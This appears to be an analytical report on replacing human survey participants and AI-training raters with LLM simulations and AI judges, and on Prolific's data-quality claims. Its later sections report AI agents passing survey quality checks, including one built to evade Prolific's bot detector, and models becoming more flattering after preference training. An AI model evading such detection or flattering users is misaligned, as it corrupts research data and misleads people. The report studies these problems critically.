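It would be unfair, though, to require the simulation to fall within the range every time. An eighth human source no different in kind from the other seven would fall outside their range on about a quarter of the questions, because each of the eight would be equally likely to give the highest or the lowest result. A simulation that lands inside the range on most questions therefore does roughly as well as another human panel would. But a simulation with moderate errors could also do this when the panels disagree widely, and the test can't distinguish between the two cases.

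When the researchers weighted the samples by age, gender, education and voting history, the differences between the human sources fell by more than 80%. If the 20-point gap in voting intention shrank by as much, it would be less than four points. A result within that narrower range would be much stronger evidence for Electric Twin than one within the unweighted range, but Lagonsin does not make clear which range the favourable result refers to.

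Weighting also affects errors in human panels differently from errors in simulations. The panels disagreed mostly because different kinds of people had joined them. Prolific's participants, for instance, were younger and more educated than those from the other sources. Researchers can correct such differences by weighting responses using census figures and past election results. A similar correction in Prolific's own study didn't help the simulations, because the errors were in the answers themselves.

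Weighting makes the results of opt-in panels agree, but the panels could still share an error, such as having too few people who dislike surveys. A panel recruited at random is a better benchmark. Respondents on the panel Pew Research Center uses take fewer than two surveys a month on average and can't open several accounts.

### Consistent but inaccurate answers

A company can't adequately test a simulation just by running it again and checking that the results agree, as research by Steffen Jahn, of Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg, and colleagues shows. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples from Prolific and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini (*Consistently Wrong*, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

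The researchers generated simulated respondents in three ways and scored how consistently the results repeated from wave to wave:

| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| All respondents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The third method was almost as consistent as the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable. Opinions of particular products and relationships between answers, both of which market researchers often want to learn, were much less so.

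The human score of 0.87 also depends partly on using the same panel each time. Prolific's samples can give similar results to one another and still differ from the public, as the British comparison suggests. In both cases, consistency measures how much a result changes when the study is repeated, not how accurate it is.

### Predicting the effects of experiments

Simulations have done better at predicting treatment effects. In the 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and colleagues collected 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and asked it to estimate the responses. Bickley reports that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Position (2025)* reports that in a 2024 test by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted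 91% of the variation in average treatment effects after an adjustment for measurement error. That test appears to be an earlier version of the *Nature* study.

But GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A strong correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented figures below show how a simulation can get the level of support badly wrong, double every effect, and still rank the messages correctly.

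| | Real support | Simulated support | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 70% | – | – |
| Message A | 52% | 74% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Message B | 55% | 80% | 5 points | 10 points |

The 20-point error in starting support cancels out when the messages' effects are calculated, so a campaign using the simulation would correctly choose message B. But it would be badly misled about whether most people already supported its policy.

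The errors cancel only if they are similar in every condition. If a model overestimates how much people trust scientists, it will exaggerate the effect of a message from a scientist but not of one from a neighbour, which may change how the messages rank. The simulation will also show no effect if every persona already chooses the same answer without a message, because no message can increase that answer's share. So the collapse that Prolific found in its personas could spoil an experiment as well as a poll.

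A researcher who planned a study around an effect estimate twice the true size would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed. Halving GPT-4's predictions would be a reasonable first correction, but the factor of two is an average from text-based experiments on Americans. It may not hold for another country, a different kind of intervention or a newer model.

The pattern of accuracy across groups also differed from the polling results. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across demographic groups, and somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Pew's twins were especially error-prone on Republicans' opinions. Different models and methods may explain this, but so may the different tasks, since a model can misjudge what Republicans think about a policy and still predict how much a message will change their minds.

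Some harmful uses also require only that a model rank effects correctly. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Someone who wanted to spread the most damaging post would need to know which one it was, but not exactly how large its effect would be.

The most accurate predictions came from combining GPT-4's forecasts with human forecasts. This helps when the two make different mistakes. If the model's estimate is four points too high and the human estimate is two points too low, their average is one point too high. Used this way, GPT-4 supplements expert forecasters rather than replacing participants. Researchers know that its forecasts were twice as large as the actual results only because almost 120,000 people had taken part in the experiments.

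## Human judgements in AI training and evaluation

AI developers pay people to judge what their models produce, and a model could replace these raters too.

### How developers use preference data

A preference dataset can contain many thousands of choices between two chatbot replies. To train a chatbot on them, a developer can first build a reward model, which learns to predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to make the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

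For evaluation, developers turn the choices into a ranking. The usual method gives each model a skill score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. In the version that Prolific uses, which allows ties:

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is model A's advantage over model B, and ν sets how common ties are. If η is 0.5 and ν is 0.2, A wins 67% of comparisons, B wins 25%, and 8% are ties. The advantage can depend on the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, so the same data can produce a separate ranking for each group.

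The case for buying these judgements from a company like Prolific depends on four claims: that who does the rating affects the result, that a model can't replace the raters, that training on model output makes models worse, and that the people the company supplies give their own answers.

### Does it matter who does the rating?

Prolific's main evidence is HUMAINE, in which 23,404 of its participants in the US and UK evaluated 28 models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work for Prolific, describe the method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited people from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each person chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to the same two unnamed models, then said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

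Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Each group also supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model on average. But this noise affects every kind of group, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered almost twice as much as politics.

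HUMAINE also shows a limit of relying on human judgements. Participants rated 65% of comparisons as ties on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety, and recommend tests designed to reveal them.

An earlier dataset by university researchers, PRISM, also used Prolific's panel. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who rated 21 models in 8,011 conversations. Meta and Microsoft were among the funders. The team thanked Andrew Gordon for advice; he was then a Prolific consultant and later co-wrote the HUMAINE paper. The team asked participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects in some conversations, which made disagreement more likely than in everyday use.

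The PRISM team then simulated what happens when a small group picks a model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the result suited the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off than when a representative group of 100 chose. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time in the US when participants compared it with up to three others.

Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of its authors also works for Mercor, which sells human data to AI developers. Participants compared a generic model with one trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and one adapted to their own. They preferred both trained models to the generic one, but adapting to the individual added little. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from a pooled sample. The experiment did not include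 a model trained on a narrow group's ratings, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the pool's diversity.

### Can a model do the rating instead?

The main objection to simulated raters is that the process is circular. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot flatters people too much. A rater built from a similar model may share the chatbot's bias toward flattery and approve the replies. Prompting the rater to answer as a 60-year-old nurse won't help if its simulation of a nurse has the same bias.

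*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were with ratings from 23 open-weight models. Without a persona, the models agreed most with white and college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale. Adding demographic personas moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A developer who used personas to make up for missing minority raters could therefore end up representing those groups' judgements even less accurately.

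Models also tend to prefer their own text, according to research that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews. Similarly, the Columbia twins gave lower ratings to creative ideas from humans. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulations of the 530 participants recovered the broad ranking of the four types of model but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. The simulations were also more affected than the participants by a reply's position on the screen.

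*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that would remain even if better models fixed all of these problems. The researchers reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants, including three commercial products, and found that most aimed to save time or money. They argue that taking part gives people some power over a technology, because they can refuse, complain, withdraw their data or report wrongdoing to a regulator. A simulation can do none of this, however accurate, and the developer gains the control that participants lose. Several of the researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which could save money by replacing participants, so commercial interest doesn't explain their conclusion.

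This is a good argument for consulting people about how AI should behave, but a weaker one for paying them to rate replies. Someone paid to choose between two replies has little say over what the developer does next. The PRISM team conceded that participation in their project was "thin", since raters don't usually share in the benefits or profits.

Supporters of AI feedback point to its speed and low cost. One estimate quoted by Agnew and colleagues put its cost at a thirtieth of that of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Even Prolific used one OpenAI model in HUMAINE to look for participants who weren't trying and another to classify the conversations afterwards, though people chose the winners. Developers can also check an AI rater by having people label a sample of the same material.

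Several recent papers report such checks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model decided whether replies broke a written rule. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a model judged advice on improving a product's design. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models chose between research plans that experts had also compared.

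Some of the agreement in these checks would happen by chance. If a person and a model each approve 90% of replies at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, an observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5.

| Task and AI rater | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
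|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, Claude Opus 4.6 (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| Design advice, GPT-5.4 | κ = 0.48 | κ = 0.72 |
| Design advice, GPT-5.5 | κ = 0.59 | κ = 0.72 |
| Research plans, GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3%, κ = 0.44 | – |
| Research plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9%, κ = 0.27 | – |
| Research plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0%, κ = 0.08 | – |

The AI rater came closest to human judgements on rule-breaking, where it had a written rule to apply. It saved people the work of applying the rule, but someone still had to decide what the rule should be. The results on research plans, where experts gave an overall preference, depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on design advice, which suggests that newer models may be better raters, even though they have shown little improvement at simulating public opinion.

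Some comparisons also make the AI look better than it is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that the best model agreed with the majority of human raters more than the raters agreed with one another, but warns that a majority vote is less noisy than one person's rating. Suppose three people and a model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time, but the model agrees with their majority 74% of the time, even though it is no more accurate than any of them.

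Raters can also give similar scores for different reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared scores from Claude Opus 4.5 with those of 50 Prolific raters on 50 scenarios that test how models behave. The model's score was within one point of the human average in 84% of scenarios, but it often cited different reasons. These differences matter if a developer intends to fix whatever the rater criticised.

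Developers don't need human preferences when they can reliably check an answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one. People may even be the worse judges of facts. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and were influenced by a confident tone. In PRISM-X, training on human preferences made models more flattering and more prone to forming relationships with users, because people rewarded this in short tests. Human ratings are most useful for learning what people like or value, though developers may still have good reasons not to give them all of it.

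### Does training on model output make models worse?

Prolific also warns customers about model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy because each is trained on the output of an earlier one. Suppose one in every hundred training texts is in a minority dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a hundred new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect, and if so, a model trained only on those texts will have no examples of the dialect. Over many rounds, more and more rare material is permanently lost this way.

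Keeping the original texts in the training data prevents this, because the dialect remains represented however many new texts the developer adds. Banks, writing for Prolific, cites a 2024 statistical analysis by Seddik and colleagues in which collapse occurs unless the training includes real human data. This supports Prolific's recommendation to mix human and synthetic data, but it doesn't show that all new data must come from people. A developer can reuse human text it already has, although old text won't cover new events or changes in opinion. Banks also claimed that bad data was making many AI models worse, but named none, and the leading models have continued to improve.

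The argument applies less directly to preference data. Models usually write both replies even when people rate them, so the human contribution is the choice between them. If another model chooses, the developer loses that outside information, which is the same circularity problem.

Model collapse has almost no bearing on simulated surveys. It happens when models train on model output, but simulated answers come from a model that has already finished training, and they normally go into a report rather than back into the model. Simulated answers lack variety the first time anyone asks the questions, so collapse isn't needed to explain it. Collapse would arise only if a company trained its next simulation on earlier simulated answers, or published them where developers might mistake them for human data.

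### Do the participants answer for themselves?

When participants paste a chatbot's answers into a survey, researchers get the machine-generated data they paid humans to avoid. Early reports suggested this was common. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) described a study of about 800 Prolific participants in which nearly a third said they had used AI for open-ended answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies.

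The best evidence so far gives a much lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants with records of 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1.00% of submissions. The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Hasso Plattner Institute, declared no competing interests.

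This fits the earlier reports better than it might seem. Although 68% of the 408 had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, few did so often, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% is also an average across all kinds of study, so the rate could be much higher in studies that require a lot of writing.

All 408 participants used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate. But about three-quarters also used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe, and people who cheat a lot may be less willing to share their chat history. If participants had used other services as often as they used ChatGPT, the rate would still be only about 2%.

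About 55% of the assisted submissions included AI content in a subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. A developer who used these submissions as human preference data would be paying people for a model's judgements.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. Researchers can pay for an answer and still exclude it from their analysis, so approval doesn't prove that they missed the AI use. But Prolific's check for AI-written answers covers only free text, and about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending the check and looking for participants who use AI repeatedly.

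### AI agents and the 100% Human Guarantee

AI agents can also complete whole surveys without a person. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that they can pass the usual quality checks. Prolific then funded a study of how often agents take surveys, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Gordon led and posted in April 2026. The team ran Prolific's own detector on 5,200 respondents recruited from 10 platforms. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the others.

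Westwood declined to take part and told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside the company could verify it, because Prolific had not given external researchers access to the detector. Two of the authors worked for Prolific and a third had advised it. Natalia Pinzón, a University of California researcher who was not involved, nevertheless called the study "rigorous".

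*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the internal test behind Prolific's confidence in the detector. The detector caught all five agents, including one that Prolific had built to avoid detection, on each of their 25 attempts, and passed all 125 human participants. But repeated attempts by the same five agents provide little evidence about whether it would catch agents built in other ways. The flagged responses in the April study were also poor, like those of old-fashioned scripted bots, whereas modern agents outperformed humans on nearly all the quality measures. Modern agents may have been rare, or the detector may have missed the best ones.

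Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing one survey is easier than staying on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code for the 2025 study, so outsiders can't fully check either side's work. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected it.

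Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher numbers, with between 6% and 41% of participants failing its AI tests on seven platforms. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, but people at home may pay less attention and fail more often. In Prolific's internal test, a set of visual illusions caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29% of the humans. The estimates may therefore differ because of the tests as well as the platforms.

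In the summary at the top of *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises customers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss." But under the terms below it, Prolific pays only for submissions that its own bot check has flagged as "low authenticity", so customers get no refund for an agent that the check misses.

Customers can't use other evidence to claim a refund. Prolific says other methods are less accurate and often flag real people. That concern is reasonable given the illusion test, but the rule also lets Prolific alone decide when it owes one. The refund comes as credit for more Prolific studies rather than cash. It also doesn't cover answers that people paste in from ChatGPT, even if Prolific's separate check for AI-written text catches them.
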